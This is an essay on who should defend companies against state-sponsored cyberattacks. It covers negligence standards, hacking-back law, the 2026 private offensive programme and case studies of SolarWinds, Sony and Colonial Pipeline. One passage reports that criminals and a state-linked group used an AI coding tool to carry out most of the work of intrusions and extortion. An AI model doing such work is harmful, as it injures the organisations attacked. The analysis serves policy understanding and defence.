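An intruder who gets into a company's network still has to find the valuable data, gain access to it and copy it out, and the company needs to detect only one of these steps. The calculation with 200 attempts leaves this out. Suppose that the intruder must take ten steps and the company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each. The intruder then finishes unnoticed 60 per cent of the time. If the company raises its chance to 20 per cent a step, that falls to 11 per cent. The true improvement would be smaller, because real steps are not independent and a good spy will disguise all of them in the same way.

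The State Department noticed the Storm-0558 intrusion about a month after it began. Its staff had set up an alert based on a log of who opened which mailbox. The alert had given false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the day after they first saw something odd. Microsoft, which ran the system, had not noticed the intrusion. The department had the log only because it paid extra for a premium licence, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give all customers such logs for free.

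Companies can also make a state's work harder. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's covert network had forced the group onto simpler equipment, which investigators found easier to identify. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, the group almost immediately resorted to phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), which two-factor logins make much harder. States have large budgets but a limited number of skilled people. The hackers described in the 2025 advisory often attacked large numbers of vulnerable devices at once. Patching its devices makes a company a worse target for such campaigns, though a state determined to break into that particular company may still succeed.

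A company can also limit the damage. A key that worked for only one customer and expired every month would have exposed only that customer, for a month at most. Harel reports that most organisations deliberately leave state attacks out of their defence plans, because they think the necessary defences are expensive and the attacks unlikely. A department store can reasonably decide not to hunt for zero-days, but not keeping logs would be a mistake, because logs help against any intruder.

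### Reasonable care

The law of negligence in the United States and Britain already distinguishes between losing and being careless. It requires people to take the care that a reasonable person would take in their position, and someone who has done that is not liable for harm that happened anyway. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

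*B* < *P* × *L*

For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, *P* should be the reduction. In the earlier example, the $15m control saves society $100m on average, so a company that skips it is careless. Against a state that would find another way in, it saves only $10m, and skipping it is reasonable. (Courts often refuse to count purely financial losses to strangers, so the legal standard may be lower than this example suggests.)

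A company's claim that its attacker was a state matters only when a state attacker reduces the value of the precaution the company left out, which is true of some precautions and not others. Retiring old keys would have stopped Storm-0558 as surely as it would have stopped an amateur. But it would be unfair to call an ordinary SolarWinds customer careless for not checking every line of an update for a Russian back door, because that would have been a huge burden with little chance of success.

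A company chooses its precautions before it knows who will attack, so a court should ask what was reasonable at that time. Suppose a security control costs $15m and would save $100m against a criminal but only $10m against a state. If the two attackers are equally likely, the control saves $55m on average, so the company should buy it. Skipping it would be a bad decision even if the attacker turned out to be a state. The company might still escape liability by arguing that the state would have got in even with the control, since the law normally requires that the carelessness caused the harm.

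A company that can foresee a foreign state's interest can also be held to a higher standard. A telecom company that holds the police's wiretap systems, for example, has reason to expect that foreign spies will want them. The Cyber Safety Review Board reasoned this way about Microsoft, whose products more than a billion people use. It also compared Microsoft with its rivals, whose practices are good evidence of which precautions are practical. But custom does not settle the matter, because a whole industry can lag behind. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did not carry them.

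A company that wants to blame a state often controls the evidence. Microsoft did not have the logs to show when or how it lost the key. In an ordinary lawsuit the person suing has to prove what happened, so poor logs may help a careless defendant. According to CyberScoop's *Cantwell claims telecoms blocked release of Salt Typhoon report*, two American carriers confirmed that the security firm Mandiant had written a report on Salt Typhoon, and Cantwell says they stopped Mandiant from giving it to her. The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating the same intrusions when the Trump administration abolished it. Without an independent inquiry, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the carriers were unlucky or negligent.

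### Do governments do better?

Governments may be no better than companies at withstanding foreign states. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled background checks for US security clearances, disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, including federal employees and their relatives. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) found that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from their own inspector general. According to the report, as quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016), basic controls that were already mandatory, along with faster use of newer tools, could have delayed the theft and perhaps prevented it. A Republican majority wrote the report about a Democratic administration, but its criticism closely resembles the Board's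 criticism of Microsoft eight years later.

OPM was a personnel office, and nobody proposes to put it in charge of the country's networks, so its failure is weak evidence about the NSA. But OPM was able to ignore its inspector general for years, and it was not alone. Coley reports that federal auditors had made about 3,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and that nearly 1,000 were still outstanding in August 2018. If the government cannot make its own agencies follow such advice, it may also struggle to defend thousands of companies that it does not run.

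SolarWinds is a better test because it involved the government's specialist defences. Nearly 18,000 customers received the infected update. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that the Russians chose far fewer to exploit, under 100 by SolarWinds' estimate, and that nine federal agencies were among the victims. Senator Ron Wyden later asked why Einstein, the federal government's system for detecting intrusions into its networks, had been ineffective. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the attack after finding the intruders in its own systems. Coley's article, published in the year of the attack, had included Einstein in its plan for protecting private companies.

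CISA agreed with Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the malware, because the back door had to contact its operators for instructions. It had seen victims with this setup who suffered no further harm. But its acting director added, in a letter that CyberScoop quotes, that the measure does not work against every intrusion and may not suit agencies that need outside connections. Security specialists told SC Magazine that a firewall alone would not have been enough. Even so, an ordinary precaution on the government's own servers could have blocked much of one of the most skilful state operations on record.

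Governments have also done well. The State Department outperformed Microsoft in 2023, and intelligence agencies know things about attackers that no company can find out. The record suggests that how well an organisation defends itself depends less on who owns it than on whether its managers replace old equipment and read warnings. It supports having the government share what it knows, but gives little support to the idea that a government would run a competent company's defences better than the company would.

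### AI and the price of skill

Step 2 also assumes that only states can mount state-quality attacks. That was becoming less true even before AI was much help to hackers. Harel points out that a few months after the SolarWinds attack, hackers attacked Kaseya, another maker of management software, using a similar technique to reach many companies through one supplier.

AI has since reduced the skilled labour that some attacks need. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of those intrusions succeeded, and the AI sometimes invented login details. Both accounts come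 from the company's own investigations.

The two reports describe a criminal and a state using the same tool for similar work. If that becomes common, a skilful intrusion will be weaker evidence that a state was responsible, and companies will find it harder to use an attacker's skill as an excuse. It would also weaken the argument that governments should take over defence against states because states are too skilful for companies. Companies would face equally skilful criminals, and a government that defended them only against states would leave them exposed to those criminals.

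States would keep some advantages that AI does not provide. They can keep attacking for twenty years without making a profit, place people inside a company, order suppliers to cooperate and protect their hackers from arrest. These advantages support step 2 better than technical skill does, and they matter most to the minority of companies that hold something a particular state badly wants.

### What any company can fairly be asked to do

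A company can fairly be asked to take the precautions it would need even if it had no foreign enemies. It should patch known flaws, require a second proof of identity from administrators, retire old keys and passwords, block connections its servers do not need, and keep and review logs. Criminals exploit the same gaps, so the company cannot call these measures a national security burden. It can also be asked to report intrusions promptly and accurately, but none of these duties requires it to defeat a foreign state's attack. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* similarly calls for enforceable minimum requirements to protect against common attacks, and for government action to deter states.

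Companies that know they are targets should do more. A reasonable starting point for a cloud provider or a large telecom company is to match its most careful competitors. Beyond some point, though, further precautions, such as screening staff for foreign agents or building systems to survive a zero-day, make sense only against a foreign state. The company may still be the only one able to take these precautions, but they will rarely save it enough to justify their cost, and it has a much stronger claim to public help with them than with basic measures such as password security.

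Small water utilities where someone handles security in their spare time are the difficult case. Negligence law does not usually lower the standard for those short of money, and the people who drink the water need it to be safe whatever the utility's budget. But a utility with a dozen employees may not have the staff to meet even the minimum standard, whether or not the law requires it.

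## What only a government may do

A bank with hundreds of security engineers can do far more against a foreign state than a small water utility can, but US law forbids those engineers to break into a server abroad, even if they trace an intruder to it. Step 3 of the argument for public responsibility is that only governments may use the most effective tools against a foreign state. Some writers add that a government that forbids companies to retaliate has a moral duty to protect them.

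### The bargain behind the ban

Jason Smith of the National War College describes this bargain in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He takes it from Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, who argued that people give up certain freedoms and the government guarantees law and order in exchange. If Jack wrongs Jill, she relies on the government to deal with him instead of taking revenge. Smith also cites the sociologist Max Weber's point that a modern state holds a monopoly on violence. A company that has traced a hacker is in Jill's position, so the government owes it something for not retaliating.

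People who give up revenge may still lock their doors, and Locke thought they could use force against an attacker when there was no time to call on the law. By the same reasoning, a government that bans companies from retaliating owes them a serious effort to find, punish and deter their attackers, but not a security team, because the ban never stopped them from hiring one.

Weber was also writing about physical force, and a spy who copies a company's files uses none. The ban on hacking back is closer to a law against trespass. States have not always insisted on a monopoly on force, either. For centuries they issued letters of marque, which licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The Declaration of Paris abolished the practice in 1856, as Aspen Digital recounts. But the United States never joined the declaration, and the US Constitution still lets Congress issue the letters.

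Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. By that reasoning, a company that has reported the same Chinese group three times and seen nobody punished might reasonably ask to regain the freedom to retaliate. This is a moral case for allowing retaliation, but it does not show that retaliation would help companies.

### Hacking back

Hacking back means that a victim breaks into the attacker's systems, perhaps to delete stolen files or disable the server behind the attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims, but it does have one for lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work by government agencies. An intrusion that would be a crime for a bank's engineer can therefore be legal for an FBI agent. A company is free to act on its own network. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, gives the examples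 of monitoring traffic and blocking whatever looks malicious.

Some victims want to strike back. When Smith worked at the National Security Council, a cybersecurity firm that had traced an intruder and was ready to strike asked him whether it could, and he explained that it would be illegal. An American hacker known as P4x retaliated on his own after North Korean hackers targeted him, disrupting the country's systems.

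People who want to loosen the ban argue that it leaves companies' skills unused. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) describes large companies that have something close to a state's intelligence capabilities and are eager to use them. In a Mercatus Center working paper, Anthony Glosson proposes legalising some active defences but making companies pay for any damage to third parties. That would deal with the externality, but only if the third parties can identify the company and sue it.

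Counterattacks pose a serious risk to strangers because attackers usually work through hijacked computers. Smith imagines an attack that appears to come from a hospital's network, where a counterattack could kill people. He also doubts that the government could supervise private strikes, since its own agencies rarely keep track of one another's strikes. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* describes critics who worry that companies would disrupt investigations already under way. Counterattacks also often achieve little, because an intruder who has copied a file can copy it again, and breaking into his server does not remove him from the company's network.

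When the attacker is a state, striking back risks escalation. If a bank disables an Iranian military server, Iran may respond by attacking a different company, or a pipeline. The bank would get its revenge but bear only part of the risk, so it would strike too often even if it always hit the right target. The US government itself held back in 2012 because it feared Iran's response, but a government can at least weigh the danger to everyone.

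### The latest attempts to loosen the ban

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a 2019 bill, would have let any victim company hack back to disrupt an attack or watch the attacker. Lawfare notes that, in practice, this would have made top-tier state groups legitimate targets for private firms. A 2025 bill on scam farms was narrower because it would have required the president to name the targets. Neither became law. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Congressman Tim Burchett introduced a bill on cyber letters of marque, which relies on the old constitutional power to grant such letters, according to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, published by Lee's office.

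The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress. In its March 2026 strategy, quoted by Lawfare, it promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". On 12 August, President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that sets up a programme for private firms to hack foreign criminal groups.

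Under the programme, a company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may also require a bond of at least $1m. The company can then collect information from other firms about who is attacking them and propose an operation. Two directors, one from each department, must approve the operation in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as a use of force under international law. The company acts under federal control throughout, and it must stop and report if it finds that it has hit an American or a computer in the United States.

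This does not repeal the ban on hacking back, so a company that does so on its own still commits a crime. The firms work as part of federal law enforcement, apparently so that they fall within the ban's exception for government agencies.

The programme also mostly leaves foreign states alone. The memorandum excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, although CSIS reads it as forbidding attacks on any group associated with a state. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A Russian gang that works for the intelligence services on some days and for itself on others would therefore be a permitted target. Oddly, the rule gives companies more freedom to attack a group when American officials know less about its sponsors.

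The law firm Buchalter (2026) illustrates the problem with an attack on Stryker, an American medical device company, by Handala, a group Buchalter treats as a state proxy. It asks what legal authority a private firm would have had to disrupt Handala before the attack. Under the August memorandum, the answer would depend on whether the state directed Handala entirely or only in part, which is hard for a company to find out.

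*US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-October the administration was still looking for leaders for the programme and had not decided how to pay or protect companies. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) suggests that participating firms might still face legal claims. American permission also does not bind foreign courts, and breaking into a server remains a crime in most countries where the server might be.

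### Tools that states hold

Hacking is only one of the things a government can do to a foreign state that a company cannot.

| Tool | What a government can do with it | The nearest thing a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret intelligence | Intercept the attackers' communications and learn who gives the orders | Study the traces they leave on its own and its customers' networks |
| Sanctions | Freeze assets and cut the attackers' backers off from American banks | Refuse to do business with them |
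| Criminal charges | Name individual hackers and arrest them if they travel | Sue them, or give evidence to prosecutors |
| Diplomacy | Protest, expel diplomats or offer concessions | Complain publicly, or leave the country's market |
| Counter-operations | Disable the attackers' computers | Join a federal operation against criminals |

Governments can also combine these tools. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies for trade secrets. The next year officials prepared sanctions, and in September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain, an agreement no company could have made. The security firm FireEye afterwards counted far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups. The decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot be its only cause, and US officials later accused China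 of violating the agreement.

### Work that companies and governments already share

Step 3 is weaker for other kinds of work. *Public-Private Cybersecurity*, Kristen Eichensehr's study in the Texas Law Review, examines four areas where the government and private companies both respond to international threats: taking down botnets, fixing software flaws, attributing intrusions to states and defending private networks.

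A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Microsoft has disrupted several by suing the unnamed operators and asking a court for control of the web addresses they use. In 2021 it used the same method against a Chinese group it calls Nickel, which had targeted government agencies and human rights organisations. A company can therefore lawfully disrupt a state's hackers without waiting for the police, but it needs a judge's approval, and the method fails when the addresses are outside the court's jurisdiction.

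Usually only a program's maker can fix its flaws, though many people may find them. The NSA sometimes reports flaws to the maker, as it did with a serious one in Windows in January 2020, but it keeps others secret for its own operations. A company that relies on an intelligence agency for defence therefore depends on an organisation with a reason to leave some weaknesses in place. NotPetya spread partly through a hacking tool that, according to press reports, the NSA had built and then lost to a leak.

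**Attribution.** In April 2016 the Democratic National Committee hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which found two Russian state groups in the committee's network within a day and published its analysis within weeks. The US government confirmed Russia's role months later. Rich explains in *The U.S. Leans on Private Firms to Expose Foreign Hackers* that officials often prefer to let firms speak first, because doing so themselves could expose their methods or limit their options for retaliation. He expects private attribution to become less reliable, since firms gain publicity by being first and have no agreed standard for how sure they must be. Governments make accusations more slowly but can name individual hackers and their military units.

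Private attribution also takes some control away from governments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence* points out that a firm that publicly reports an intrusion can force officials to respond sooner and more strongly than they wanted. Companies can therefore push their governments towards retaliation even when they are not allowed to retaliate themselves.

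Companies do most of the work of defending their own networks, and a government that wants to help needs them to believe its warnings. The New York Times reported that an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee about Russian hackers in September 2015, seven months before the committee called the security firm CrowdStrike, and that the technician who took the calls was not sure the agent was genuine.

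A government that privatises a service normally chooses the contractor and can dismiss it, but no government appointed CrowdStrike to publicly blame Russia for cyberattacks. If private attributions are wrong, voters have nobody to hold to account. Carr has the same worry about private companies' lapses in defence.

### Two court-approved clean-ups

In 2021 and 2023 the FBI removed state hackers' code from privately owned American computers without first asking the owners. The Justice Department has described how the first operation worked.

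1. In January and February 2021 hackers exploited unknown flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software for organisations that run their own servers. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group. The hackers left "web shells", small scripts that let them come back and send the server commands.
2. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. A fix closed the flaw but did not remove a web shell that was already there, and hundreds of servers still had them weeks later.
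3. In April the FBI obtained a search warrant from a federal court in Texas. Since 2016 a single judge has been able to approve remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country, if they lie in five or more judicial districts.
4. Agents connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it.
5. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, and the FBI tried to notify the owners by email.

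The operation removed one group's remaining web shells from hundreds of servers. The FBI did not install Microsoft's fixes or look for other malicious code, so an owner who had ignored the warnings could be hacked again.

The second operation concerned Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that American agencies accuse of hiding in critical infrastructure in order to disrupt it in a crisis. The group had taken over hundreds of small routers in American homes and offices, mostly old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. It sent its traffic through them, so an intrusion into a power company could look like a connection from an American household.

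In December 2023, again with warrants from a Texas court, the FBI sent the routers commands that deleted the malicious code and blocked the machines that controlled it. It had tested the commands on the same models. But nobody could update the routers, and the block lasted only until the owner restarted the device. The security firm SecurityScorecard reported in November 2024 that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the network. The FBI had delayed the group and cost it money, but the owners still needed new routers.

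The routers belonged to third parties who had no idea that anything was wrong and little reason to care. A power company targeted by Volt Typhoon could not lawfully access them, and Cisco and Netgear had stopped supporting them. Only a government with a warrant could clean up all of them at once. The cleanup benefited every company that Volt Typhoon might have attacked through them, so it is a better example of step 3 than retaliation is.

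The FBI's power to alter hacked computers under a warrant worries civil libertarians. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers concerns about privacy and judicial overreach in these operations valid, and wants legislators to set limits. Search warrants traditionally let police search for and seize evidence, but the main purpose of these warrants was to change how someone's computer worked. The case for them is that the FBI did very little on each machine and that Chinese hackers already had access to it. A broader operation, in which agents installed updates or searched for other intruders, would do more good but be much harder to reconcile with the owner's rights.

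### Google's request for help

According to The New York Times, Google's engineers responded to the 2010 intrusion by gaining access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source. They found signs on it of intrusions at other companies. If they accessed it without the owner's permission, it was the kind of act the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids, but prosecutors brought no charges. Google also announced that the attack had come from China, and the US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, asked the Chinese government for an explanation.

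After that announcement, the press reported that Google was seeking the NSA's help. The Washington Post wrote that the two sides were designing the arrangement so that the agency would not see users' searches or emails. A privacy group later sued for records of any dealings between them, and in 2012 a federal appeals court let the NSA refuse even to confirm that it had a relationship with Google. Such secrecy may protect the agency's methods, but it also prevents customers from checking what a company has given in exchange for help.

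### What limits the government's help

Privacy law is one reason for Google's caution. Since 1986 federal law has generally barred email providers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages without a warrant or other legal order, though providers may disclose some information to protect their own systems. So the NSA cannot simply read the traffic on American companies' networks.

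Companies also have their own reasons to keep their distance from government agencies. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA and its British partner had tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad, three years after Google had asked the NSA for help. Google sped up its encryption of those links. The Carnegie Endowment finds that companies are wary of working with the police because they worry about their users and brands, do not know what becomes of their tips, and fear getting drawn into criminal cases.

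To make cooperation easier, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA) lets companies share technical signs of attack with one another and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits for doing so, as long as they remove personal information they know is irrelevant. It also lets companies defend their own systems, but not by breaking into or seriously harming anyone else's.

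Congress passed the act for ten years. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), and Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. A House defence bill would renew it until 2035, with the support of 35 business associations, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). At the start of December, negotiators were working on another stopgap funding bill, into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*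 (2026). The September extension was part of a similar bill.

If the act lapsed, company lawyers would probably become more cautious, but renewing it may not achieve much. Participation in the government's free exchange fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, while the act's legal protections were fully in force.

The agency CISA is also short of staff. It has lost about a third of its workforce, and it planned to keep only 889 of about 2,540 employees working during the autumn 2025 government shutdown. In October 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, was preparing exercises to help infrastructure operators isolate damaged systems and restore services, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*.

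CISA's workload is about to grow. A rule under a 2022 law will require most sizeable companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CISA could use the reports to find patterns that no single victim can see, but only if it has enough analysts to read them.

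### By law and by habit

The law reserves a few tasks for the government. Only officials, or firms working under their control, may enter other people's computers without consent, whether the owner is a Chinese intelligence officer or an American with an old router. Only officials may tap foreign communications, impose sanctions, bring federal charges or negotiate for the country.

Companies, as well as governments, may name the attacker, warn other likely victims, look for software flaws and ask a court for control of a botnet's addresses. People often expect governments to do these things, and secret intelligence can make governments better at them, but companies frequently do them first.

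The government cannot enter a company's network without the company's consent or a court order. People who want Cyber Command or the NSA to guard private networks routinely are therefore asking for a new government power, rather than for the government to do a job it has neglected.

The government may perform the tasks on its list but is not required to. A company that may not retaliate has a fair moral claim to some response on its behalf, but the president decides whether to impose sanctions and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. They may hold back to protect a source or a trade negotiation. A company that disagrees can complain to Congress or the press, but it would be very unlikely to win in court.

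## Two government responses: Sony Pictures and Colonial Pipeline

A company cannot force the government to respond to a cyberattack, so past responses are the best guide to what to expect. The president dealt with both the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, but the government responded to them very differently. It punished North Korea for the Sony attack and left film studios to manage their own security, whereas after the Colonial attack it ordered pipeline companies to improve theirs.

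### Sony Pictures, 2014

Sony Pictures Entertainment planned to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un, on 25 December 2014. On 24 November, staff found a threatening message on their screens from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The attackers had copied a huge amount of data and then disabled thousands of computers. Over the next few weeks they published unreleased films, employees' Social Security numbers and executives' private emails.

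The hackers had got in by emailing malicious software to Sony employees, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that they had also stolen a systems administrator's login and spent about two months exploring the network before they damaged anything.

It is hard to judge whether Sony should have caught the attackers in those two months. Joseph Demarest, who ran the FBI's cyber division, told a Senate committee that the malicious software would probably have got past 90 per cent of the defences in private industry. But a leaked audit from that September had found more than a hundred devices that the company's security team was not monitoring. Both could be right, since antivirus programs would not have recognised new software, but a team watching closely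 might have noticed someone copying so much data.

Once the attack was visible, Sony took its whole network offline, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and clean up, and called the FBI. The FBI's *Update on Sony Investigation* praised the company for reporting the attack within hours.

No federal agency had been protecting Sony's network, but the NSA had seen part of the attack. Officials told The New York Times that the agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010 and saw the first emails to Sony in September. Sony did not know that North Korea was sending them. Nothing about the emails looked unusual, so the NSA did not know they would matter more than all the others. This is the problem Rosenzweig described, in which an intrusion looks much the same whatever its purpose.

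On 16 December the attackers threatened cinemas that showed *The Interview* and referred to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no credible intelligence of a plot against cinemas, but the largest chains dropped the film anyway and Sony cancelled its release. Two days after the cancellation, President Obama told reporters that Sony had "made a mistake" and that he wished the company had spoken to him first. He did not want a foreign dictator to impose censorship in the United States. Michael Lynton, the studio's chief executive, replied that the cinemas had made the decision, not Sony. The studio released the film online on 24 December and in several hundred independent cinemas the next day.

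Obama was asking private companies to take a risk for the public's benefit. If a threat against one film fails, every studio is a little safer, but the cinema that shows the film faces the danger and any lawsuits. The chains therefore had good reason to give in, even if refusing would have been better for the country. The government could have given them more reason to show the film by offering to pay for extra security or cover their losses. Instead, it gave them an intelligence assessment, and the president then criticised the studio.

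**Naming the attacker.** The FBI blamed the North Korean government on the day of Obama's remarks, 25 days after the attack became visible. Levine (2014), in *FBI Blames North Korea for Sony Hacking*, reported that the bureau accused North Korea of trying to harm an American business and suppress Americans' freedom of expression. The FBI cited internet addresses linked to North Korea, similarities to earlier North Korean malware, and tools like those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. It withheld other evidence to protect its sources.

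Several private security specialists were unconvinced, since attackers can reuse other people's code and route their traffic through other people's computers. The NSA's access to North Korean networks would explain why the government was more confident than its published evidence seemed to justify, but outsiders could not check that. The most detailed account yet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018), did not come until September 2018.

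**Punishment.** Sillers's *Obama imposes new sanctions on North Korea in response to cyberattacks* (2015) notes that Obama had promised a "proportional response" to the Sony attack. On 2 January 2015 he signed *Executive Order 13687* (2015), which let the Treasury freeze the American property of North Korean officials and state bodies. Greenberg Traurig's *U.S. Imposes Targeted Sanctions on North Korea* reports that the first targets were three government bodies and ten individuals. The order also banned those individuals from entering the United States.

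The sanctions were probably more of a signal than a serious economic penalty. The United States had already sanctioned all three organizations, North Korea's main intelligence agency and two trading companies involved in arms, over weapons. Most of the ten individuals represented one of those companies abroad, and North Korea already did little business with the United States. The White House called the sanctions the "first aspect of our response" (Miller, 2015, *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack*). North Korea's internet connections had failed for several hours in late December, but the US government never claimed responsibility.

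Almost four years after the attack, prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer, with one count each of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit computer-related fraud, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. charges North Korean hacker over Sony, WannaCry incidents*. They said his group had also attacked AMC Theaters and a British production company that was making a drama about a nuclear scientist held captive in North Korea. AP's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that Park was believed to be in North Korea, so a trial was unlikely.

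The charges are also evidence that the sanctions did not stop the group. Prosecutors linked it to the Bangladesh bank theft of February 2016 and to WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017. Both came after the United States publicly blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions. The response may still have discouraged other attacks on American studios, but that effect cannot be measured.

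Sony later told investors that investigating the attack and restoring its systems had cost tens of millions of dollars. That figure doesn't include the harm to the studio's employees, whose medical and financial details were exposed.

In April 2015 Obama signed a broader order allowing sanctions on foreigners behind significant cyberattacks, whatever their country. His administration also set up a centre to combine what the intelligence agencies knew about cyber threats. These changes helped the government identify and punish attackers but gave film studios no new security duties.

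### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline's system runs 5,500 miles and carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries to the South and East. It moves about 100 million gallons a day, roughly 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, gave these figures at a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the record of which was published as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

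Early on 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Attackers had installed ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. They had also copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours. The attackers belonged to DarkSide, a Russia-based criminal gang that supplied ransomware to partners for a share of the proceeds.

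They got in through an old account on the company's virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees connect from outside. The account should no longer have been in use, and it needed only a password. Blount said that the password was complicated and that the company's own security tests had missed the account. WaterISAC (2021), which shares threat information among water utilities, relayed a Bloomberg report that the intruders first used the stolen password on 29 April, eight days before the ransom note.

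Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the computers that control the pipeline. The company shut it down anyway because it could not tell how far they had got, and Blount told the committee that a one per cent chance that they had reached those computers would have been reason enough. He said the whole system was shut down little more than an hour after the note was found (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*).

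The pipeline stayed shut until the afternoon of Wednesday 12 May. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles along the route to look for physical damage and ran a few short sections by hand. Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, according to Senator Josh Hawley. Panic buying made the shortage worse, and Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol.

### Why the pipeline was not better protected

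Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had counted the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy. He answered, "I would not say that we approached it that way." He added that the board had never refused money for security and that the company had spent over $200m on computer systems in five years, a figure that includes more than security. Hawley pointed out that the company had paid its owners $670m in 2018 alone.

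The owners had much less at stake than the public. A payment of $670m a year is about $1.8m a day. The pipeline carried about $300m worth of fuel a day at that week's pump price of around $3 a gallon. A day's shutdown did less than $300m of harm, because some drivers could buy fuel elsewhere or wait, but the harm to drivers could easily have been many times the harm to the owners.

However, this externality does not explain the breach. Closing an unused account costs almost nothing, and the company paid a $4.4m ransom, so a careful company would have closed the account even if it considered only its own losses. Colonial had overlooked the account rather than decided against closing it. A rule that requires companies to look for such accounts could also help with that mistake, but a subsidy probably would not have.

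Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had tried to arrange a voluntary review of Colonial's cybersecurity, but the review had not taken place. Blount denied that the company had refused it and blamed the pandemic and an office move. He also doubted that the review would have found the old account, since the review worked like a questionnaire. He may be right, but the episode shows how easily a company can postpone a review when there is no penalty for doing so.

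### The emergency response

Colonial called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in CISA the same day. The company passed on technical signs of the attack, and CISA published some of them so that other operators could check their own systems. Colonial's hired specialists did the work on its network. The Energy Department became the company's single point of contact for the rest of the government, and Blount briefed officials there every day. He found having one contact extremely valuable because his managers did not have to explain the same things to every agency.

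The government's most distinctive contribution was to relax its own rules so that fuel could reach drivers in other ways. Regulators allowed lorry drivers to work longer hours and carry heavier loads, and relaxed petrol standards in some areas. The Department of Homeland Security gave a company permission to move fuel between American ports on a foreign ship, which the law normally forbids. No pipeline company could have waived these rules. Officials did not need to know anything about the attacker to issue the waivers, which would have been just as useful after an earthquake.

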